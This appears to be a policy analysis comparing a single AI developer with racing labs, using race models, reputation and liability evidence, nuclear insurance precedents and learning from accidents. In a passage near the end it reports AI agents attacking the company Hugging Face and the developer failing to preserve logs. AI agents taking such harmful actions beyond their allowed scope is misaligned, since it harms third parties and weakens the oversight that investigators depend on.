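Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month (3 per cent a year) and a prize worth half the industry's value. He sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The racing lab's threshold is then 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, disregard for the other labs' losses for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

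| | Hazard a month's delay must save | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures come from a working paper by one author, and some of them are inputs to its model. The 75 per cent is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. The table therefore shows how much labs would slow down if the scenario were right and the incentives changed, but it can't be evidence that they race this hard.

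The share of the gap that the contest accounts for also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the probability under the common rule. If he first makes each lab count the losses its research imposes on the others, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the damage is also more willing to gamble for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent when Gan starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe.

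With a single developer (N = 1), the contest term disappears and only r remains, so a monopolist behaves exactly as the common rule would require. This is the most precise form of the argument for a single developer, and on Gan's numbers the gain is very large. But the monopolist would have to be very patient, because it would use only 0.06 per cent of its computing for capability research, which is almost none, and would take nearly six years to do what a race would finish in 18 months.

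In the same calculation, a less patient monopolist takes more risk. Its threshold is its own discount rate, so at 9 per cent a year (0.75 per cent a month) it would run the same 12 per cent risk as the three labs, even without a contest. At 33 per cent a year, a rate that a venture investor might apply, the risk would be 33 per cent. If nobody will accept more than 12 months of delay, the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent even at the best common pace. The pauses MacAskill hopes for, of a few months each, are closer to this case than to the 69 months.

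### Losses outside the industry

Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff. He points out that it is not a social optimum, because it leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. A monopolist that matches the common rule therefore leaves out these gains and losses too.

Adding the outside losses takes one more step. Let W be the discounted value of the single developer's stake and L the loss that a catastrophe would impose on outsiders. A month of delay costs the developer rW and saves V(W + L) in expected losses to everyone. If outsiders gain nothing from speed, the delay is worthwhile whenever

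$$V \ge \frac{rW}{W+L}$$

When outsiders would lose nine times as much as the developer (L = 9W), counting their losses lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.025 per cent a month. Suppose the stake is worth $1 trillion and a month's delay would lower the hazard by 0.1 per cent. The delay would cost the developer $2.5 billion and save it $1 billion, so it would not delay, even though doing so would also save outsiders $9 billion.

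Nine may be far too low for the accidents that people fear most. If each of eight billion lives is valued at only $100,000, human extinction costs $800 trillion, or 80 times a stake of $10 trillion. The developer would lose everything it has, but it can't lose more than that, and courts, insurers and customers can't make it pay more afterwards.

Outsiders may also lose from delay, for instance if they are ill and AI would have found a cure. If they lose G for each month of delay, the threshold becomes (rW + G)/(W + L). When G equals rL, this is r again and the monopolist's pace is right for everyone. If G is larger, the monopolist is too slow. So external harm leads to excessive speed only when outsiders' potential loss in a catastrophe, relative to their gain from speed, is greater than the developer's. This seems likely for extinction, where the loss includes everything outsiders might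 have gained later, but it is less clear for smaller accidents.

In Gan's baseline, race pressure adds far more risk than a developer's disregard for harm to outsiders. Replacing three racing labs with a single developer lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, and having that developer take harm to outsiders into account could remove at most the remaining 6. This comparison assumes that the single developer is patient. If it discounts the future at 33 per cent a year, 33 points of risk remain, and only concern for outsiders would give it a reason to go more slowly.

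*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a less favourable view of the monopolist. It models firms whose profits and risk of disaster both rise as they develop a technology, and that can end any further risk by stopping. A monopolist stops once the yearly risk of disaster reaches the rate at which development raises its profits. In an invented example, if another year of work would permanently raise profits by 10 per cent, the monopolist will continue at any risk below about 10 per cent a year. If it also counted losses to outsiders, and these were nine times its own, that limit would fall to about 1 per cent.

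### Whether fewer developers are safer

Most proposals for a single developer would probably begin with a partial merger, and the models give conflicting predictions about its effects. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. But if any player passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the danger depends only on the least cautious player's choice.

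In this model, two is the worst number of rivals, provided that nobody values winning more than survival. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide the contest, while the catastrophe is just as bad for each of them. In Gan's model, adding a lab gives each lab one more rival to beat, and each lab takes a smaller share of the danger into account. The table compares both models with Armstrong and colleagues' original model.

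| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues, μ = e = 1 | Polborn, prize worth 0.1 of survival, strongly decisive contest | Gan, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 39% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 35% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 32% | 81% |

The levels depend on chosen parameters, so only the direction within each column means much. Polborn's figures are for the safest outcome that rivals could sustain, but in his model they can always end up at maximum recklessness instead. In all three columns, the result is better with one developer than with two. Merging five developers into two improves the result in two of the models and worsens it in the third.

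Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to Gan. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stayed out would suffer the disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" in a model of investment timing. A single developer has no such reason to continue, because if it abandons a project that isn't worth the risk, nobody else will carry it out. This seems a stronger argument for monopoly than the general claim that competition makes developers hasty.

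Still, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only in some environments. Dziuda favours reducing the number of competitors and giving extra support to those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that even without a merger, a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it win the race and still be very safe, because its rivals are too far behind to threaten it.

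Merging rivals also reduces race pressure less if they can watch each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms never stop before a monopolist would, but they may stop at the same point if each sees immediately when the other stops. This happens when a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits by the same proportion whatever the firm's own technology. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because those teams choose a safety level once, while the firms in *Racing to Ruin* can respond to what they see.

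A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can slow down and speed up again as safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they keep pace with safety because neither wants to lose its profits. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they bore any of society's losses.

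The two-firm model doesn't cover a firm without a rival, but we can use its payoffs to work out what such a firm would do. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 4 per cent, a rival's equal progress lowers them by 2 per cent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If two evenly matched firms race, each gains one percentage point more profit growth than if both kept pace with safety, so they can agree to hold back once the hazard exceeds 1 per cent a year. A lone firm gains two points by going at full speed, because no rival's progress reduces its profits, so it would hold back only if the hazard exceeded 2 per cent. At a hazard of 1.5 per cent, two rivals might therefore agree to hold back, while a lone firm would go at full speed.

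The monopolist in Gan's model has no such extra gain, because Gan fixes the total value that the industry receives on completion. It is unclear which assumption suits frontier AI. When competition drives down the profits from new models, companies give up less profit by holding back together, and a monopoly would end that competition.

### Racing that would remain after a merger

The calculation for N = 1 applies only to a developer with no rivals anywhere. If the United States merged three equal labs and faced one equally advanced Chinese project, the number of competitors would fall from four to two. In Gan's model this lowers the risk from 81 to 53 per cent, still far above the 6 per cent for one developer. In Polborn's example it raises the risk from 35 to 42 per cent. Neither model was built for this case or accounts for the longer lead that pooled computing power might bring.

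Governments may also accept more danger than companies would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival state seemed unacceptable. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the model, growth would be highest if both cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other, and the threat of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse.

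*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If so, a government that understood its own interests could slow down even with a rival abroad. That would help several regulated labs as well as a merged project.

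Teams inside the project might also compete, as Hadshar and Davidson warned. Suppose two teams set their own pace and compete for a prize, such as control of the next stage, worth a tenth of the project's value. With Gan's other figures, and if each team cares only about its own share of the project, the threshold is 1.25 per cent a month, five times the threshold for a unified developer. But both teams answer to the same leaders, who can impose one pace or stop rewarding the faster team. Internal rivalry is therefore a smaller objection than foreign rivalry, if the leaders want to control it and know how fast each team is moving.

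Hadshar and Davidson also pointed out that rivals can compete on safety, which a merger would end. In none of these models can a developer win customers by being safer. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff, so he could not have found such an effect. This omission matters more for harm to customers than for harm to outsiders, because customers will pay for a system that doesn't delete their files but have less reason to pay for protecting strangers. Some defects, however, harm both groups. An AI that ignores its user's intentions is a bad product and may also endanger everyone else. MacAskill's idea that commercial incentives might solve alignment depends on this overlap, and for defects of this kind a monopoly could be somewhat less safe.

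A monopoly is only one way to reach the threshold r. In Gan's model, a binding limit on every lab's capability research works equally well with three labs. Immediate publication of all capability findings would too, because no lab could then get ahead. Voluntary restraint by one lab achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the common pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

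More safety work also falls short without a speed limit. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which provides for controls and audits but doesn't restrict speed. Gan calculates that if every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing, the risk from racing would still be 54 per cent, partly because the labs would race faster. The risk would be 4 per cent if the labs did the same safety research under a common rule.

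A common rule would keep several developers for overseers to compare, while a merger would not. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because a lab that secretly sped up would improve its odds of winning the race while the others waited. Inspectors would need to detect cheating before the lab benefits from it. A single developer with no foreign rival has nobody to cheat, but someone outside it still needs to make it take into account the losses of people who have no stake in it.

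## Who pays when bystanders are harmed

Lost sales, lawsuits and insurance premiums can all make a company bear losses it causes others. How well each works depends on who the victims are and whether the company's customers can go elsewhere.

### How a crash costs an airline money

An airline's passengers are both its customers and its most likely victims. After a crash, other passengers hear the news within hours and can book with another airline. Savage lists the costs the airline itself may bear: the loss of the aircraft, lost staff time, compensation to passengers, cargo owners and people on the ground, higher insurance premiums, lost bookings and a higher cost of raising capital.

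Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, but an airline can't insure against passengers staying away. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tried to measure this loss of demand. They found little or none after crashes before deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of it after crashes since then. They also looked at share prices. Such studies estimate how an airline's shares would have moved with the market around the day of a crash, and treat the difference between that and the actual movement as investors' estimate of what the crash will cost the company.

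The fall in share value was statistically significant, but Borenstein and Zimmerman judged it quite small compared with the total social cost of an accident. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average fall at $4.5 million and the temporary loss of demand at about 15 per cent of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. If a crash kills 100 people and we value each life at only $1 million, shareholders lose less than 5 per cent of what the victims lose.

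Investors seem to care who caused a crash. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit*, studied 56 crashes and counted the airline as at fault in the 34 that official investigators had blamed on the pilots or the maintenance. As Funari (2011) recounts in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, they argue that the other crashes had no effect on the airline's share price. This suggests that the market penalises signs of carelessness more than bad luck, as a good incentive should, but that depends on an investigation that can tell the two apart.

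Competing airlines' share prices after a crash can indicate whether passengers switch airlines or become afraid to fly. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, measured how far each competitor's routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. If passengers switch, the closest competitors should gain most, while a general fear of flying should hurt every airline. They found evidence of both effects in data from 1978 to 1996. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the death toll, since *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* reports that competitors gain when a crash kills few people and lose when it kills many.

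Share prices also fall in larger samples, but it is not clear that managers respond. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, cite a study of 138 disasters between 1962 and 2003 in which airlines' shares fell 2.8 per cent within a trading day. In their own sample of 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019, share prices became much more volatile after an incident but settled within sixty days. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, argue that such movements reflect short-term trading and give airlines no direct motive to become safer.

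A monopolist's customers can't switch to a competitor, so of the two effects that Bosch and colleagues separated, only the general fall in demand would remain. Companies that had built their business on a single developer's systems would also find it hard to do without them. Borenstein and Zimmerman's results from before 1978, when regulation restricted passengers' choice of airline, fit this expectation but give it little support, because the effect after 1978 was weak too.

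### When the victims are outsiders

Suppose an electroplating company pours toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but the company's customers receive the same plating and have no direct reason to go elsewhere. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, use this example to explain why reputation might do little to prevent pollution. They test the idea by comparing the fall in a polluter's share value with its legally imposed fines, damages and clean-up costs. Any further fall would be a loss of reputation, because it would mean investors expect customers or suppliers to leave.

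The published version of *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) concludes that legal penalties discipline polluters and that reputation contributes little. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, the study covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58 per cent when it first reported formal charges.

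In the 148 cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26 per cent of the company's market value, while the shares lost only 0.62 per cent. The share loss is so small partly because some cases reached the press only at settlement, when investors probably already knew about them. Without those cases, reputation accounts for about 20.5 per cent of the loss, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Karpoff and Lott had earlier attributed more than 90 per cent of the loss to reputation in fraud cases, where the victims are people the company trades with. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* reports that companies that misstated their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much in reputation as in legal penalties.

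*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and extended the analysis to more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the newer data, and the reputational loss was again insignificant on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

These studies can't prove that harm to outsiders never damages a reputation. The 20.5 per cent estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or well above 20.5 per cent. The 2005 sample comes from one newspaper and ends before social media, which may have made customers and employees less forgiving. Fraud also differs from harm to outsiders in more than who the victims are, because it shows that a company lies, which is a concern for anyone who deals with it.

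The severity of the cases matters even more for AI. Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge in the 1999 version that polluters may have lost little reputation because the average violation did little harm. They also removed five cases with extreme penalties from the main comparison, including the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. Removing it makes sense in a study of ordinary violations, but the result is then very weak evidence of how customers respond to a mass killing of outsiders. They might respond strongly, but customers of a single AI developer could leave only if they had an alternative.

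### Liability and its ceiling

If customers won't punish a company for harming outsiders, the whole penalty has to come from the law. In standard economic theory, the expected penalty should equal the harm done to society. Actual penalties are only loosely related to harm. In the 1999 sample, neither the type of violation nor the size of the company explained much of the variation in fines and clean-up costs. Karpoff and colleagues describe the penalties as highly variable.

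Lawsuits may still make companies more careful. Funari compared American airlines' safety with the lawsuits and regulatory fines they had faced in earlier quarters. The fines averaged $25,000 and had a negligible effect. Ten more lawsuits in a quarter were associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries later. But the number of accidents and incidents did not fall, so it is unclear whether the airlines had become more careful. The lawsuits also concerned harm that an airline could afford to pay for.

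Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, described in 1986 what happens when it can't. He called this the judgment-proof problem: a company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns, so it ignores the part of any loss above that amount. If precaution costs x, the probability of an accident is p(x), the harm is L and the company has A to lose, then

$$\text{society's cost} = x + p(x)L, \qquad \text{company's cost} = x + p(x)\min(L, A)$$

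A company's expected cost from a loss equals society's as long as the company has at least as much at stake as the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss by half a percentage point. It saves society $500 million in expectation, five times what it costs. A company with only $10 billion at stake saves $50 million in expectation, so it declines. It would need $20 billion at stake to break even on the precaution.

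A merger could help here. Three developers with $10 billion each would all refuse the precaution, but a merged developer with $30 billion at stake would save $150 million and accept it. This argument for concentration doesn't depend on racing. It holds for losses that the merged company's assets could cover. If the loss were $10 trillion, both the separate companies and the merged one would ignore nearly all of it.

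An accident can cost a developer's owners more than its victims can collect. If a developer is worth $500 billion because investors expect large profits, an accident that ends those profits destroys most of that value, so its owners have good reason to prevent one. But victims can claim only what the company still owns, plus its insurance. A company can reduce that amount further by putting its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts or regulators make the parent company pay.

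Compulsory insurance can restore the company's incentive to take precautions if the insurer can observe them. In the example, an insurer covering the full $100 billion would save $500 million in expected claims if the company took the precaution. If the insurer passed on even a quarter of that saving through a lower premium, the company would gain by taking the precaution. An insurer that couldn't observe precautions would have to charge careful and careless companies the same, so insurance would compensate victims without making accidents less likely.

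### Nuclear liability as a precedent

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI because its worst accidents mainly harm outsiders and can cost more than the operator owns. Nuclear law concentrates responsibility on the operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. For a serious accident, they generally don't have to prove negligence either. The paper adds that an operator remains liable for damage done by third parties, such as saboteurs, if its security was inadequate.

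In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits this liability and sets out who pays. Congress passed it because private companies would not build reactors if they faced unlimited claims that no insurer would cover, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all the large American reactors, including the one that had the accident, each owe up to about $166 million per reactor. They pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so full payment would take almost seven years. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the pooled payments total roughly $16 billion.

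Above that amount, the industry owes nothing. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims cannot sue for it. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the insurance layer at the time. No accident has triggered the pooled payments.

| Source of money | American nuclear power | A single AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $500 million per site, from a pool of insurers | Possible in principle, if insurers will cover it |
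| Pooled payments | About $166 million for each of some 95 reactors | No other developer to contribute |
| Above the cap | Nothing owed; Congress may provide more | Depends on the government, which may also own the developer |

A single developer would lack the pooled payments, which provide about 97 per cent of the money. With only one reactor in the pool, about $666 million would be available in total. Lawmakers could set a much higher charge, and a rich developer might be able to pay $16 billion by itself. But it would have to pay just after an accident had damaged its business, whereas most owners in the nuclear pool would still be selling electricity.

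Pooling also gives owners a reason to care about each other's reactors, since a disaster at a badly run plant would cost the owner of ten reactors elsewhere about $1.7 billion. But it weakens a careless owner's incentive to prevent accidents, because others pay most of the bill and everyone pays the same per reactor whatever their record. A single developer would bear its own costs in full up to any cap, instead of sharing them with competitors, but it would lack the supervision that comes with a pool.

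Critics of the act call the cap a subsidy, because the public bears the losses above it without receiving a premium. The industry replies that operators pay for their own insurance, and that the government has never had to pay for an accident at a commercial reactor. Both statements can be true, since a guarantee has value even if nobody ever claims on it. The size of the subsidy is uncertain. Dubin and Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force. Heyes and Liston-Heyes revised this to around $2 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office arrived at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimate depends on how likely an accident above the cap is and how much it would cost, and three severe accidents worldwide are too few to determine either.

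The cap weakens the incentive to take precautions whichever estimate is right. An operator and the rest of the pool would together pay at most $16 billion in damages, so the precaution in the earlier example would save them $80 million, less than it costs. Regulators therefore have to require it. This follows from Shavell's theory, which holds that liability alone is too weak when losses can exceed what anyone could pay, so some direct control of safety is also needed.

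Japan set no cap on TEPCO's liability, but the company could not have paid for the Fukushima accident on its own. The law required only 120 billion yen of financial cover for the site, and compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times that amount. The government created a public fund to lend TEPCO the money, took control of the company in 2012 and made the other nuclear utilities contribute. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, but the company survived because Tokyo needed electricity. A government that depends on its only AI developer would be under at least as much pressure to rescue it, and a developer that expects a rescue has less to lose than the full value of its assets.

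France comes closer to the arrangement a single developer would need, since EDF has no domestic competitor to share its losses. Under the Paris and Brussels conventions, EDF owes up to 700 million euros for a major accident. The French state adds up to 500 million, and all the member countries together provide another 300 million. Governments thus provide the additional money that other operators would provide in America. The total of 1.5 billion euros is less than 1% of the 430 billion that France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, has estimated a major accident would cost. The French state also owns EDF, so most of the remaining loss would fall on French taxpayers and the victims, whatever the law said about liability.

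### Liability and insurance proposals for AI

Most AI developers face ordinary liability law, which is much less specific than nuclear law. In American negligence cases, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found the owners negligent. That reasoning would be useful against a single developer, whose own habits would be the only custom in the industry. Someone would still need to tell the court what precaution the developer could have taken instead and what it would have cost.

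Kierans and colleagues propose that developers document their risks and their decisions about them, using templates based on nuclear practice. A federal body could certify developers that comply. The proposal cites the Price-Anderson Act as an example of how a liability cap can encourage companies to accept such standards. Offering a cap in exchange for compliance looks doubtful for a single developer. The documents would help courts and inspectors, but the cap would reduce the developer's incentive to prevent harm, which is already too small, and there would be no pool of other developers to help compensate victims in return.

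The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of negligence, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Bystanders as well as customers can claim for death, injury, property damage and loss of data. In September 2025, US Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Either law would help victims less after an accident large enough to bankrupt the developer than after a smaller one.

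To address that gap, the law professor Gabriel Weil would hold developers strictly liable for certain dangerous AI activities, require insurance, and have courts add punitive damages when an accident reveals the risk of a much larger one that nobody could pay for. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. The court would add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk while it could still afford to.

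This proposal suits a single developer better than most because it doesn't require competitors or a pool. Its main weakness is that the damages depend on the court's estimate of the risk. If the court uses one in a thousand when the correct figure is one in a hundred, the damages are ten times too small. The proposal also works only if smaller accidents of the same kind tend to come before the large one. A developer that guards against ordinary failures but neglects rare ones might never pay anything.

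Private insurance has a similar difficulty, since insurers have almost no history from which to price the worst losses. Some are withdrawing from AI cover instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that removes harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. After almost seventy years, nuclear insurers provide $500 million of cover per site, and a $100 billion AI accident would require 200 times as much.

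Cristian Trout, who has written on the nuclear precedent for AI, would make the state the insurer of last resort and have it charge developers a fee based on their risk. This avoids the main objection to the Price-Anderson cap, because the developer pays for the guarantee and can pay less by becoming safer. The state could at least set fees for several developers by ranking them against each other, but for a single developer it would have to estimate the absolute risk, and it would be charging a customer it could not risk losing.

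### When the state is the developer

All these schemes assume that victims can sue the developer and that paying hurts whoever made the decision. Neither is certain for a state project. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, people can sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but they can't claim punitive damages or rely on strict liability. They also can't sue over decisions that involve policy judgement, and the choice to deploy a powerful AI system would probably count as such a decision.

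This exception is wide enough to have blocked claims by people living downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada. In 1984 a federal judge ruled that the government had negligently failed to warn them about fallout and awarded damages in ten cases. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987 because the law left the conduct of the tests to officials' discretion. In 1990 Congress set up a compensation scheme that paid eligible residents $50,000 each, more than three decades after most of the exposure. The government had enough money throughout, but the residents had no way to make it pay.

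An international project could be even harder to sue, since treaties usually give international organisations immunity in national courts. Under MacAskill's scheme, the project would hire companies to do the work. Victims could sue those companies instead, but the companies wouldn't ultimately pay if the project had promised to cover their losses. The American government already promises this to contractors at its nuclear sites. The founding states could waive immunity and agree on a compensation fund in advance, much as the nuclear conventions do.

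Such a fund would compensate victims, but it might not make the project much safer. A government can pay $100 billion by borrowing or raising taxes, so it is not judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. But the officials who approve a deployment don't pay that money themselves. They risk losing their careers, losing an election or being prosecuted. Those consequences don't grow with the number of victims as damages do, and foreign victims can't vote against the officials.

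### Whether the developer's own people are at risk

One reply is that a global catastrophe would kill the developer's owners, managers and staff along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to avoid it. In this respect a developer is more like an airline, whose crews share the passengers' risk, than a chemical plant.

The reply is partly persuasive. Suppose 10,000 people work for or own the developer, and each values their own life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. Together they would lose $100 billion if everyone died. A $100 million precaution that cut the chance of this by half a percentage point would be worth $500 million to them, so they would take it even if no court could make them pay damages.

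A precaution that costs the same but cuts the chance of extinction by only 0.05 percentage points is worth $50 million to the 10,000, which is less than its cost, so they would rationally decline it. They are about one in 800,000 of the world's population, and on the same valuation the precaution is worth $40 trillion to everyone together. Personal danger keeps a developer from taking very large risks of extinction, but it leaves a wide range of smaller risks that make sense for the people inside the company and not for everyone else.

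Even that protection applies only if the people in charge believe in the danger and would be among its victims. People who think an AI system is likely to kill them are less likely to apply for the job, so a developer may end up with managers who estimate the risk lower than most experts do. These managers may also have far more money, power or fame to gain from success than an average person. Many serious accidents would not kill everyone. An AI-assisted attack on a poor country's power grid, or an epidemic for which the developer's staff got the first vaccines, could kill millions of people without harming anyone at the developer.

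## Accidents that cannot be undone

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would still need to know how to prevent it. The aviation and nuclear industries learned much of this from their own accidents, because people survived to investigate and could apply what they found to the next aircraft or reactor.

### The Comet and Three Mile Island

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland made about 50 changes to deal with the causes it thought most likely, including fire. Flights resumed in March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

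Britain then withdrew the aircraft's certificate, and engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a complete Comet in a water tank. They repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin split at the corner of an opening after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The navy had meanwhile raised much of the Elba wreckage from the seabed, and it showed a similar failure starting at an opening in the roof. The cause was metal fatigue, and the stress at the corners was far higher than the designers had calculated.

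De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test section had withstood more than 16,000 pressure cycles. But the company had earlier put the same section under about twice the normal pressure to check its strength, which unintentionally made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had undergone that overload. Afterwards, manufacturers tested whole airframes for fatigue, and regulators required them to show that a cabin would either resist fatigue or hold together after one part had cracked. A strengthened Comet entered service in 1958.

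The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 began with a fault in the pumps supplying water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down as designed and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, but the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Readings from other instruments led them to think, wrongly, that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. According to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by the organisation scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, investigators blamed badly designed instruments and alarms, and poor emergency training.

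The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to show the actual position of such valves and to improve control rooms, training and emergency procedures. The operators also founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. They had a strong motive, because public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science.

In both cases the investigators had physical evidence and more machines of the same design to examine, as investigators still do today. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe a recent example in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2018, a fan blade broke off an airliner's engine after 32,636 flights. Investigators traced the break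 to a fatigue crack and compared it with a blade that had failed in 2016 after 38,152 flights. They also reported that inspectors had found 15 more cracked blades, which had averaged about 33,000 flights. Airlines can use these figures to estimate when to look for cracks.

Investigators of AI incidents have had less evidence to work with. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI did not give outside investigators access to the internal model mainly responsible and had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' logs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

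### Trial and error as a safety strategy

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning this way in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers before they appear, from resilience, the capacity to cope with them afterwards. Requiring proof of safety before anyone tries something new depends on predicting what will go wrong, which people usually can't do, as the Comet's fatigue test illustrates. Wildavsky preferred many small trials, which expose unexpected errors while the damage is still limited. Successful trials also bring benefits, including wealth and knowledge that make society safer later. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and have good reason to expect.

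His critics thought this depended too much on the errors being small. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power in 1980, had already objected that trial and error makes sense only if people can survive the errors and notice them in time to correct them. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), studied how American regulators had handled several dangerous technologies. They found that regulators first guarded against the worst outcomes and then learned from tests and experience.

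Three Mile Island fits their account better than Wildavsky's. The operators could learn from a half-melted core because engineers had anticipated a serious accident and included a containment building before any commercial reactor had melted. Whether a single AI developer can rely on trial and error therefore depends on whether it has a comparable safeguard in place before an accident.

A small model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that every accident teaches the industry enough to halve the later accident rate, and that every accident has a probability q of being irreversible. The chance of surviving n accidents is

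$$P(\text{survive } n \text{ accidents}) = (1-q)^n$$

After five accidents, the rate has fallen to one thirty-second of its original level. If q is 1 per cent, the industry has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving all five, so learning by accident works well. If q is 10 per cent, that chance is only 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that the industry destroys itself before it becomes safe.

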